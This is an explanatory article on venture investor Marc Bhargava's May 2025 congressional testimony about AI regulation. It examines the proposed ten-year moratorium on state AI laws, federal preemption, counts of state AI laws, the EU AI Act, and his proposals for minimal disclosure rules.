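# Marc Bhargava on AI Regulation and US Leadership

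## Who is Marc Bhargava, and what was Congress deciding when Bhargava testified?

Marc Bhargava is a managing director at General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies and expects most of its return from the few that grow very large. On 21 May 2025, he testified about artificial intelligence before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He asked Congress for a national framework, a single set of federal AI rules, rather than a "patchwork", the critics' word for many state AI laws that differ in definitions, duties and enforcement. He also told members that the United States owed its lead in AI to its startups and not to Big Tech, the largest technology companies.

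When Bhargava testified, Congress was considering legislation to impose a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most AI-specific laws. The subcommittee's parent committee had approved the moratorium one week earlier, and the full House voted on it the morning after the testimony. Much of the questioning that day is hard to follow without the text of the proposal.

### From Harvard to General Catalyst

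Bhargava graduated from Harvard College in 2008 and received an MBA from Harvard Business School in 2016, according to his firm's profile, General Catalyst's *Marc Bhargava*. CogX's *Marc Bhargava*, a conference biography from his years as a founder, lists his jobs. He started at the consultancy McKinsey, where he advised energy trading companies. He also worked in private equity at Castanea Partners, which managed about $1 billion, and led financial partnerships at Airbnb. He co-led investments at Brainchild Holdings, an early backer of consumer and health companies such as Warby Parker and Oscar Health, and of blockchain projects including Filecoin and Algorand.

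Bhargava then co-founded Tagomi and served as its president. The New York brokerage launched in December 2018 to trade Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies for large investors. Until then, such investors had mostly used over-the-counter desks, which arrange one-off deals between two parties, as Roberts (2020) explains in *Coinbase acquires crypto trading firm Tagomi in all-stock deal*. Tagomi instead sent orders electronically to many exchanges to find the best price. It aimed to become a "prime broker", an intermediary that lets clients trade across all the venues in a market and, when it offers the full service, borrow as well.

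Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, announced on 27 May 2020 that it was buying Tagomi entirely with its own stock. Neither company disclosed the price. A source familiar with Tagomi told Roberts it was close to $100 million, while The Block's *Coinbase shakes up the crypto prime broker race* (2020) cites two sources for a range of $70 million to $100 million. The business is now Coinbase Prime. Bhargava later cited Tagomi's trouble with state-by-state rules as a reason to want federal ones.

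At the time of the hearing, Bhargava co-led what General Catalyst calls its Creation strategy, which he now leads. The strategy covers incubation, in which the firm helps start companies, and AI-enabled roll-ups, which are companies that buy service businesses in one trade and automate part of their work with AI. He also makes early-stage investments for the firm.

### What General Catalyst had at stake

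General Catalyst began in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about 25 years before the hearing. Bhargava told the subcommittee that the firm had about 200 people and offices in the United States, London, Berlin and India. In his written statement to the subcommittee, *Testimony of Mr. Marc Bhargava* (2025), he wrote that it had backed more than 800 startups, including Airbnb, Stripe, Snap, Canva and the defence company Anduril. In December 2023, the firm had described itself to senators as one of the largest investors in emerging AI in the United States, Europe and India (Carlson, 2023, *Teresa Carlson, General Catalyst Speaker Statement*).

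In the official transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), Bhargava names some of General Catalyst's AI holdings: Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models; Mistral, which he called Europe's leading AI company; and Hippocratic AI, which makes software for nurses and had someone in the audience. General Catalyst co-led a $50 million first funding round for Hippocratic AI in 2023, according to the American Hospital Association's *General Catalyst’s 4 Priorities for Health Care* (2023). At the time, Hippocratic AI was building a language model to talk to patients about bills, diet, negative test results and other matters that don't involve diagnosis.

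The firm therefore had a financial interest in the outcome. A company that sells AI across the country pays to comply with each state's rules, and its investors bear part of the cost. Hippocratic AI is probably the clearest case of the three because, according to another witness, disclosure to people affected by AI in health care was a common theme in state legislation. Bhargava also has a personal interest. He told the subcommittee that he was an angel investor, someone who puts private money into very young companies, but his statement did not name any of them. His General Catalyst profile lists investments that include the AI companies Harvey AI, Codeium and Together AI.

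His argument may still be right. An investor who has watched founders pay for lawyers may know the cost of compliance better than most legislators do. But the "startups" in this portfolio range from firms of a few people to Anthropic, which Bhargava described as one of the leading American AI companies. A rule that would put one of the small firms out of business might barely affect Anthropic.

The firm also has a policy arm, the General Catalyst Institute, which it set up in 2024. At its founding, General Catalyst announced that the Institute would work with governments on policies that help startups, educate officials about new technology, and write policy guidance for founders. Its first president was Teresa Carlson, who had run public-sector divisions at Microsoft and at Amazon's cloud business. At the launch, Carlson advised engaging government early and telling it that "light touch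 regulation is good, over-regulation stomps out innovation" (Washington AI Network, *Exclusive Interview*, 2024).

Maryam Mujica now leads the Institute, which helps portfolio companies with advocacy, regulatory risk and access to markets that policy shapes. General Catalyst lists Bhargava's testimony among its AI policy work on the Institute's page, next to a letter to the White House about the administration's AI Action Plan and a study of the standards under the European Union's AI Act. In his statement, Bhargava offered his views "on behalf of GC", so they are best read as the position of a firm with an organised policy programme.

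### Preemption, and how a moratorium differs

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which puts federal law above state law. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), an explainer sympathetic to the proposal, says preemption can happen when a state law conflicts with a federal one, when Congress intends to occupy a whole field of regulation, or when Congress writes into a statute that states cannot enforce certain laws, which lawyers call express preemption.

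When Congress preempts state law, it often writes federal rules on the subject in the same statute. A moratorium suspends something for a fixed period, whether or not anything takes its place. The 2025 proposal was designed as a moratorium and took the legal form of express preemption. Supporters used that label, and so did opponents such as Cantwell (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. The proposal had no federal AI rules to replace the state ones, so it differed from the national framework that Bhargava requested, although both would override state law.

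Democrats pressed this point at the hearing. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, complained in a statement that Republicans had gone straight to a ban on enforcement instead of writing a law to govern AI with a preemption clause tailored to it. Frazier and Thierer answer with the precedent of the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, in which Congress stopped states from imposing multiple and discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce without creating a federal tax in their place. The act is a fair precedent for the method but a weaker one for the scale, because it dealt with one kind of state measure, while the AI moratorium reached design, documentation, liability and much else.

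### What the moratorium said

Section 43201(c) of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years from enactment. Because the ban was on enforcement, legislatures could apparently still have passed AI laws, but neither new nor existing ones could have been enforced during that time.

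The definitions were broad. An AI system was any software, hardware, tool or utility that operates "in whole or in part" using AI. An automated decision system was any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, to "materially influence or replace human decision making". A simple statistical formula for scoring rental applicants would count as an automated decision system, even though an engineer today would not call any part of it AI.

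Four exceptions followed. States could go on enforcing laws that:

- have the primary purpose and effect of removing legal obstacles to AI or helping its deployment;
- have the primary purpose and effect of streamlining licensing, permits, zoning, procurement or reporting in a way that helps people adopt AI;
- impose no substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposes it, or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same way on other systems that do a comparable job;
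- impose no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

The allowance for generally applicable laws mattered most politically. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had chaired the House AI Task Force, told the hearing that states could keep enforcing any law that did not specifically target AI, including their statutes on fraud and deceptive business practices. Frazier and Thierer give the example of a state's general privacy law, which would still bind an AI company that handles personal data. If the state amended that law to require impact assessments only from companies using AI, the moratorium could block the amendment.

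The committee's text joins the four items with "and". Read strictly, it would save only laws that met all four conditions, which would exclude ordinary fraud statutes because helping AI is not their primary purpose. Frazier and Thierer treat each item as enough by itself, and only that reading fits what Obernolte said. Congress probably meant it that way, though a court might have had to settle the matter.

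The wording changed slightly before the House voted. The later version covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had entered interstate commerce, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. It exempted laws that carry a criminal penalty (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*).

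### The $500 million and the budget bill

The ban was part of Section 43201, which opens by giving the Department of Commerce $500 million, available until 30 September 2035, to replace old business systems with commercial AI, adopt AI models and strengthen cybersecurity. Obernolte said it made no sense to spend that much on federal AI while a growing number of state laws interfered with the effort. In a statement that a colleague read out, Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chairman, argued that if the patchwork of state laws held AI companies back, the tools the government needed might never exist or might cost taxpayers more.

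There was also a procedural reason to keep the two together. The section was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions that have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one. Frazier and Thierer report that supporters pointed to the $500 million as the budgetary connection, while the National Conference of State Legislatures argued that the moratorium's main effect was to limit state authority. The legislatures' argument seems stronger. Guthrie's argument works for general office software, but the ban also covered laws on election deepfakes and rent-setting algorithms, which have no obvious connection to Commerce Department purchases.

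The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the part of the bill that contained the moratorium by 29 votes to 24, in a session held on 13 and 14 May. It made no changes and defeated three Democratic amendments, each by 29 to 24, according to its *Full Committee Markup* (2025). The House passed the whole bill by 215 to 214 on 22 May. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July, a decision that Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls a clear rejection.

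### The hearing of 21 May 2025

Bhargava testified before the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade at a hearing titled "AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership". Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the hearing, said its purpose was to determine how Congress could support the industry's growth "without losing the race to write the global AI rule book". He did not mention the moratorium in that statement of purpose, and the subcommittee was not voting on it.

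Two days before the hearing, the Republican staff circulated a memo whose questions favored one side. They covered the extent to which a patchwork of state laws was undermining American competitiveness, how the EU's AI Act served as a cautionary tale, and what the United States risked if China moved faster. R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* reproduces them. Democrats wanted to talk about a vote that had already taken place. Yvette Clarke of New York said the discussion should have come before the vote, and Kathy Castor of Florida said Republicans were putting the cart before the horse. About halfway through, Obernolte said the hearing had "kind of turned into a debate about the proposed moratorium".

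Bhargava was one of four witnesses. Sean Heather, a senior vice president at the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, spent most of his time on the faults of European regulation and said, when Obernolte asked, that the Chamber would support a moratorium. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked Congress to impose one. He had proposed the idea in 2024 and co-wrote the explainer on its terms. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the AI industry, opposed a moratorium. Kak said that about half of state AI bills dealt with deepfakes, and that Congress should treat state protections as a minimum and build on them.

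Bhargava's position was harder to classify. He told the subcommittee that inflexible or premature regulation could push innovation offshore, and that "a complete absence of guardrails" could harm society and erode public trust. He therefore concluded that a national framework was better than a patchwork of state policies. Neither his written statement nor his opening remarks mentioned the moratorium.

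## Why does Bhargava want federal AI rules instead of state ones?

Bhargava's written statement puts the preference for a national framework in one sentence and says little in support of it. Most of the reasons came out when members questioned him. Assembled, they run roughly like this:

1. States are adopting more and more AI rules, and the rules differ.
2. Differing rules burden startups more than they burden Big Tech.
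3. States cannot keep up with the technology.
4. Congress faced the same problem with the early internet and solved it with a national law.

Bhargava's case for federal rules depends mostly on the burden that state rules place on startups. If few state rules bind private companies, or if the rules exempt small firms, a national framework has less to fix than the hearing suggested.

### How many state AI laws are there?

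Bhargava did not say how many AI bills the states had taken up, but Representative Guthrie said in his statement that there had been over 1,000 since January, and Representative Obernolte said that figure made the matter urgent. Most bills never become law, however, and a startup has to obey only the ones that pass. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counts 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025 and 144 enacted, or about one in eight. In 2024, legislators introduced 634 and enacted 99.

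Even the count of 144 laws overstates the burden on companies. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains that the count includes laws on study committees, education budgets and self-driving cars. Of the 144 laws, 67 deal with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Another 22 bind only public bodies, and 27 impose no duties on anyone. The remaining 28 place specific duties on private companies that build AI or use it in their business. MultiState describes most of these as narrow, often confined to one profession or use.

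Kak said that about half of proposed legislation concerned deepfakes, but that figure fits the laws much better than the bills. Deepfakes make up 46 percent of the laws states passed in 2025. Among bills, even the most common theme in the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, the public sector's own governance, accounts for only 223 out of more than 1,000. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) covers 1,033 bills, and the categories where deepfake bills would mostly fall (criminal use, elections and child sexual abuse material) come to about 16 percent of them. If Kak confused bills with laws, the mistake weakened her own argument. She was defending what states had done, and a company whose product has nothing to do with faking real people can ignore nearly all of the deepfake laws they passed.

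The pace of new state AI laws has stopped rising. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, uses a somewhat different count and finds 109 new laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal threats to override state law may have discouraged some legislatures. Still, each year's laws add to the earlier ones, so the total a company has to check keeps growing.

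State chatbot laws are probably Bhargava's best evidence that AI rules differ between states. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026. According to Brennen, most of them build on earlier laws in California and New York, requiring warnings that the chatbot is not human and measures against self-harm and sexual content involving minors, but they differ on age checks and parental supervision. The startup advocacy group Engine points out in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that California's law exempts customer-service bots, while Georgia's SB 540 covers chatbots embedded in other platforms and has no such exemption. A founder who adds a help chatbot to an app could be subject to one state's rules but exempt from another's.

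### Why would differing rules favour Big Tech?

Bhargava's reason was that Big Tech has "buildings full of lawyers" and startups do not. Complying with each state's law has a fixed cost, which is a heavier burden for a small company. Suppose that working out what one state's law requires and documenting compliance costs $20,000 (an invented figure). Complying in ten states would then cost $200,000, which is 10% of the funding of a startup that has raised $2 million but only 0.0002% of the revenue of a company that brings in $100 billion. Thierer made the same argument to another House committee in September 2025, citing Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, as a case where compliance costs fall hardest on small firms (summarised in R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*).

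Part of that cost arises even when no law applies, because someone has to check. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) tells readers to plan for 50 different regulatory frameworks. The law firm sells compliance advice, so it has reason to exaggerate, and the count of private-sector laws suggests it does. But a founder without a lawyer cannot easily tell which of the 50 frameworks to ignore.

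Kak said that an "army of Big Tech lobbyists" had fought Colorado's AI law, which seems to conflict with Bhargava's view that such laws give the biggest companies an advantage. The most likely explanation is that a law can cost every company money but cost small firms proportionally more. Bhargava's claim can therefore still hold, but it doesn't follow that preemption would help startups at Big Tech's expense, since both would save money.

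### What does the Tagomi example prove?

When Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, asked about the practical effects of a patchwork of state rules, Bhargava cited Tagomi, his former cryptocurrency brokerage. He said Tagomi had to operate across different states and found it very hard to compete with a larger company because "we didn't have the lawyers or the compliance teams".

The problem he described is familiar in that trade. Most states require a business that moves customers' money to hold a money-transmitter licence, and each state handles its own applications. Since 2015 New York has also required a separate licence for virtual-currency businesses, known as the BitLicense. At the hearing, Bhargava did not name any licences, give any costs, or mention any state that Tagomi had stayed out of. He also did not say that compliance had forced Tagomi to sell itself to Coinbase less than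 a year and a half after launching, though the sale could be read as a small firm giving way to a big one.

The comparison with AI is also loose. A company that needs a licence cannot lawfully serve customers in a state until it has one. Most state AI laws work differently. By November 2025, MultiState had identified 26 with private-sector duties. The closest to a licensing requirement is an Illinois law that reserves psychotherapy for licensed professionals, which shuts out AI therapists. The others require companies to disclose something, keep a human in charge of a decision, or avoid a particular practice. These duties cost money, but a startup can usually begin selling while it works on them.

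Hippocratic AI, which makes software for nurses, would have been a better example. Three laws on the same list could apply to it. Oregon bars anything nonhuman from using certain nursing titles. California bars AI products from using words that imply they hold a health care licence. New Mexico has told its board of nursing to write standards for AI in nursing. The company could probably satisfy both Oregon and California with one carefully chosen product name and set of marketing copy. But New Mexico's standards could require changes to the software itself, and if other nursing boards wrote different standards, the company would have the trouble Bhargava described.

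### What do the laws cost, and do they exempt small firms?

Nobody at the hearing could say what complying with the patchwork of state laws would cost. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who had voted against his state's AI law as a legislator, asked Heather for data. Heather gave an estimate of 330,000 euros for complying with one element of the EU's AI Act. On Colorado, he said, "I don't know that there is good data out there", because the law was not yet being enforced. His organisation, the Chamber, was still asking for numbers 17 months later. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote on its behalf that Colorado's Department of Law had provided no quantitative analysis of what its latest rules would cost businesses.

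Critics of preemption point to this gap. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, reports having seen no systematic evidence that state AI laws have materially slowed innovation. That is a fair reply to the claim that the laws have already done damage, but a weaker one to a warning about the future, because the broadest of them never came into force and so had no effects to measure beyond what companies spent preparing for it.

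That law was the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Kak said it made common-sense demands for basic disclosures in high-impact settings and for assessments to check that a system does what its maker claims. Jared Polis, the governor who signed it, said it created "a complex compliance regime" and later backed the moratorium. Colorado's legislators postponed the law to June 2026 and then replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, so the complaints evidently persuaded them at least partly.

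California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two other state laws that featured most in the debate, came after Bhargava's testimony. Both require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The three laws differ considerably in how they treat small firms.

| Law | Treatment of small firms | Status in December 2026 |
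|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) | Excused some businesses with fewer than 50 employees from part of the paperwork for using AI; no general exemption for developers | Repealed before it took effect; SB 26-189 replaces it from 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Main duties apply only to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's after the final negotiations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

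The New York date comes from AI Law Tracker, a compliance website. Colorado's attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding. The AI company xAI sued over the original act in April 2026, and enforcement is suspended as a result, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

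The startup argument hardly applies to frontier models. Of the General Catalyst investments that Bhargava named to the subcommittee, Anthropic is the obvious candidate for SB 53's main duties, and it can afford lawyers. The argument is stronger for automated decisions. Colorado's new law on them will take effect on the same day that California begins applying its own rules under its privacy act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different and notes that many systems may escape California's rules because those rules apply only to businesses the privacy act already covers. A small company selling hiring software in both states would have to work out separately whether each state's rules apply.

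Kak also noted that many small businesses buy AI instead of building it, and others build products on a large developer's model. When such a product causes harm, she said, Big Tech's lobbyists argue that the smaller firm is responsible, even though it lacks the information to know what went wrong. Bhargava did not answer this point. A law that makes large developers disclose more would help these startups. State rules can therefore hurt some startups and help others, depending on where they sit in the supply chain.

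### Can states keep up with the technology?

Bhargava told John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, that states lack the capacity to keep up with all the new AI models and products. Elsewhere in the hearing, he said that models change every three to six months. "Keeping up" could mean acting quickly or understanding the technology well enough to write sensible rules.

The evidence on speed supports Kak, who pointed out that states had acted on deepfakes well before Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, two days before the hearing. By then states had enacted 116 deepfake laws, according to MultiState's *Congress Follows the States in Criminalizing Sexual Deepfakes*. Twenty states had restricted deceptive AI in election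 campaigns before their 2025 sessions began, according to R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025). Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, listed privacy, social media, self-driving cars and AI as subjects that take Congress "forever". Bhargava partly conceded the point when he urged Congress to move faster than it had in the past.

Bhargava has a stronger case that the federal government understands AI better than the states do. Thierer told the subcommittee that when Colorado officials went back to study their law, they could not settle what counted as a "developer", a "deployer" or a "consequential decision". The federal government has specialists whom few states could match, notably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had already produced a framework for managing AI risks. But that expertise does not guarantee well-drafted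 laws, as the House's moratorium text defined automated decision systems broadly enough to include a simple scoring formula.

Rapid change can also be a reason to avoid a single national rule. Richards, a law professor who testified to the House Judiciary Committee, argued that AI is at such an early stage that states should keep experimenting, and that law can help new technology by giving consumers reason to trust it. Weinberg adds that several regulators will address issues that one would miss. Colorado's experience gives some support to state experimentation, even though many people thought its law unworkable. The state repealed the law within two years, before it applied to anyone. Congress seldom reverses a law that quickly, and the same mistake in a federal law would have applied nationwide.

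Bhargava made the remark about states' capacity when Joyce asked whether the patchwork of state AI laws puts patients' lives at risk. His reply was muddled and stopped short of saying that it does. He said he did not believe the patchwork was "preventing deaths", or that it was good for companies trying to improve health care, and that federal rules would let the technology spread faster and "save more lives quickly". This implies that delay leads to avoidable deaths, which may be true, but he cited no product that state law had held back. Several state health laws of 2025 are also meant to protect patients. Maryland and Nebraska, for instance, bar insurers from refusing care solely on the basis of an algorithm.

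### Did Congress fix a patchwork for the internet in 1996?

Bhargava cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to show that a national framework works. His written statement says that when the World Wide Web was new, states enacted a patchwork of laws on "privacy and fraud", and that Congress then passed the Act, which set up the national framework that let the internet grow. When he read the passage aloud, he said "various issues" instead of "privacy and fraud". The spoken version is easier to defend, because the Act did not replace state privacy or fraud law.

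The Act dealt mostly with telephones, broadcasting and cable. It opened local telephone service to competition and stopped states from shutting out new carriers, though states could still protect consumers with rules that treated carriers equally. Section 230, the part that mattered most for the web, generally protects a website from being held liable as the publisher of what its users post. Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, that had exposed an online service to a defamation claim because it moderated its message boards. State law had therefore come into conflict with a young industry, but the conflict concerned defamation.

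Section 230 overrides state laws that are inconsistent with it. For example, a state can prosecute a swindler who advertises on a website but generally cannot hold the website liable for the advertisement. State laws consistent with the section stay in force, and it expressly preserves those similar to the federal statute on the privacy of electronic communications. Section 230 defeats some privacy claims against websites over users' posts, but it did not displace state privacy law as a whole, which has grown. Every state now has a law on telling people about data breaches, and about twenty have general privacy laws, starting with California's in 2018. Members of both parties confirmed at the hearing that no national standard had replaced these laws. Clarke called one overdue, and Obernolte spoke of Congress's struggles to enact one.

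The internet therefore developed under a national rule on liability for users' posts and a patchwork of privacy laws. This supports preempting state law on one carefully chosen question, which is much less than a national framework for AI, even if the liability rule mattered more, as a defender of Bhargava could argue and many historians of the web would agree. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 would have been a better example for him. Many states had passed differing laws on unsolicited commercial email, and Congress replaced most of them with one set of federal rules, keeping the state laws against falsehood and deception.

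Obernolte drew a different lesson from privacy. He said states acted first, became attached to their own frameworks, and are now the main opponents of a federal standard, so Congress should act on AI before the same thing happens. This is a stronger reason to act quickly than anything in the 1996 story. But Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, blamed Big Tech's lobbying for the failure of the last privacy bill. In June 2026 the two proposed a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In late November the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency can erase such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

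## What rules would Bhargava accept, and did Bhargava back the moratorium?

Bhargava's written statement ends with four recommendations, none of which would have Congress require anything of an AI company:

1. Investors should demand transparency, bias mitigation and ethical standards before a company reaches product-market fit, the point at which customers clearly want what it sells.
2. Developers should adopt model cards, algorithmic audits and red-teaming early, as "an industry best practice".
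3. Industry, academia and civil society should write standards and stress-test AI systems together, because the government cannot govern AI alone.
4. The government should support AI with sandboxes, pilot programmes and public research money.

A model card is a short standard document that states an AI model's purpose, limits, training data and test results. An algorithmic audit is a structured check of a system's data, behaviour or effects, often by an outsider. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system behave badly.

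Bhargava made his firmest commitment to regulation that day under questioning from Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican. She asked whether disclosures like model cards should be voluntary, required only for high-risk uses, or required across the industry. He said they should be required "as long as it is minimalistic", but did not choose between the last two options. On this point he was probably closer to Kak, who called transparency the bare minimum, than to Thierer, who endorsed voluntary standards when Lee questioned him next.

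### From investment checks to federal rules

Bhargava based his federal framework on General Catalyst's own procedure. He told Bilirakis that the firm makes four checks on every AI company before investing, and he later proposed four matching rules to Lee, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript.

| Subject | What General Catalyst checks | What Bhargava proposed for federal rules |
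|---|---|---|
| Training data | What data the company uses, and how it collects and filters them | Disclosure of how developers gather data |
| Training process | The systems in which the company trains its models | Reports on how developers train models |
| Outputs | Stress tests of what the models produce | Testing by people and by other parties' AI models |
| Possible harms | The founder's written account of what could go wrong | The same account from every company, startups included |

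Bhargava told Kean that rules about process would last longer than detailed technical rules, because models change so often. That seems right, since a duty to say where training data came from applies both to a chatbot and to whatever replaces it.

"Minimalistic" is harder to define, and a rule can be so light that companies comply without disclosing much. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones document that describes the company's practices only in general terms.

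Bhargava did not say who would enforce his rules or what the penalties would be. He told Lee there had to be an agency with people who could hold a real conversation with companies, but he didn't name one. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, suggests how much work remains in writing such rules into law. It would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for model cards and would put a federal centre in charge of licensing auditors. But Bullock points out that the centre could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor, while a developer that hired one and ignored the advice might face no penalty.

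Outsiders also have no obvious way to verify an investor's private checks. Bhargava gave the subcommittee no results from them and named no company that General Catalyst had turned down. General Catalyst makes the checks before it invests, so by his own account of the technology they could be out of date within six months. The firm has some reason to be careful, since a scandal can destroy the value of its stake. But founders with several offers can choose the investor who asks the fewest questions. Bullock sees the same weakness in an Illinois law under which AI companies pay their own auditors, and expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble.

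### The healthcare sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a trial in which a company uses a product under relaxed rules while regulators watch the results. Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, asked Bhargava for successful examples. He named Hippocratic AI, which might benefit from a sandbox but was not an example of one that had worked. He proposed putting healthcare AI into sandboxes where the government, the companies and their investors could all watch its progress, and then writing the rules from what they learned.

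This would at least produce evidence before regulation, which critics of premature rules should want. Bhargava left out most of what a patient would ask about, such as who must consent to the trial and who pays if the software causes an injury. His list of observers is also odd, because an investor in the product has a financial stake in the result.

General Catalyst has since used the word "sandbox" more loosely. Its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary on the Trump administration's plan, welcomed the plan's emphasis on regulatory sandboxes and again cited Hippocratic AI. It then described the firm's own subsidiary, the Health Assurance Transformation Company, as functioning as "a health innovation sandbox". The subsidiary has invested in the hospital system Summa Health and brings hospitals, insurers and General Catalyst's portfolio companies together. The venture may well improve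 care, but the description mentions no regulator, so it is not the supervised trial Bhargava recommended to Congress.

### Was Bhargava right about Europe's rules?

Bhargava based much of his case for light rules on what he saw as excesses in European regulation. When Guthrie asked what went too far, he cited a clause, "I think it was Article 10", that required a dataset to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. He said he had probably never seen a dataset free of errors in more than a decade of working in technology.

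Those four requirements match the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The version adopted in 2024 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of their purpose. This requirement applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. European legislators had already softened the standard that Bhargava criticised by the time he testified, about a year later.

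He would have done better to complain that nobody yet knew what "the best extent possible" meant in practice. The EU had left such questions to technical standards, which General Catalyst's Institute had just studied with the German AI Association. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site about the study, reports interviews with 23 European AI providers, including Mistral. Standards bodies were planning about 35 standards, most of which would be ready only at the end of 2025 or in early 2026. A company needs six to twelve months to implement one, yet most of the high-risk duties were then due to apply from August 2026. The article puts the cost of compliance for smaller firms at roughly €200,000 a year or more.

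Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) have interests of their own. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems, and Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute. Their study's cost figure therefore deserves some caution, but the problem with the timetable doesn't depend on trusting them.

Bhargava also told Trahan that European companies backed by his firm had sent auditors material on three models, waited more than a year and never really heard back. He didn't name the companies or the law. The law was almost certainly not the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, less than ten months before the hearing. Its duties for general-purpose models like Mistral's began only in August 2025.

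The most likely legal basis for the audit is the GDPR, which lets national authorities demand documents from a company that handles personal data. It may also have been the EU's rules on medical devices, which require an outside body to approve some health software before sale. Or perhaps a customer asked for the audit and no regulator was involved.

The story is about slow auditors, whatever the law was. Bhargava himself told Lee that the people who asked for the material might not know how to evaluate it. Lighter rules would shorten the queue, but so would hiring staff who understood the models.

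### Did Bhargava support the moratorium?

Bhargava did not use "moratorium" or "preempt" in his written statement or spoken testimony. The claim that he supported the moratorium comes from Obernolte, who summarized the other witnesses' positions before asking Heather for his. Obernolte described Kak as very opposed, Thierer as strongly supportive, and Bhargava as "supportive but with some caveats". He never asked Bhargava whether that was accurate. When he came back to Bhargava, he agreed with him about the need for regulatory certainty, and then Obernolte's time ran out.

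The description is a reasonable inference. Bhargava told Joyce that the country needed a federal solution "instead" of the patchwork of state laws. A national framework that left every state law in place would only give startups another set of rules to follow, so his argument requires some kind of preemption.

But the moratorium offered preemption without a framework, and Bhargava had warned that having no guardrails at all could cause real harm. He also urged members to turn the House AI Task Force's report into law. According to Pallone's statement, the task force said preemption had both benefits and drawbacks, recommended that Congress study it, and advised precise definitions if Congress went ahead.

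In *Transcript*, Hendrix (2025) picked one quotation to represent each speaker. The quotations from Thierer, Heather and Kak are about the moratorium. The one from Bhargava is the sentence in which he prefers a national framework to a patchwork.

On the public evidence, Bhargava favoured preemption as part of a national framework and took no position on a moratorium without one. He may have said more in his written answers to members' follow-up questions, which the printed hearing lists at page 229 but the government's web edition omits.

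The firm's later publications do not settle whether Bhargava backed the moratorium. Its August 2025 commentary does not mention preemption, although it appeared less than two months after the Senate removed the moratorium. The commentary advises founders to evaluate a state's "innovation and regulatory environment" when choosing where to launch, which treats differences between states as something a startup can use. General Catalyst's list of the Institute's policy work includes a response to a White House request for information on AI regulatory reform, but no entry mentions preemption or the moratorium.

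### Which should come first, the pause or the rules?

Thierer and Heather wanted the moratorium first. Thierer wrote in his testimony that state mandates and European regulation together squeeze American innovators, and he said at the hearing that a moratorium would give them "breathing space". He said consumers would still be protected because civil rights law and the laws against deceptive practices already apply to AI. Heather called the moratorium a timeout and said Europe would never allow its member states to regulate AI separately.

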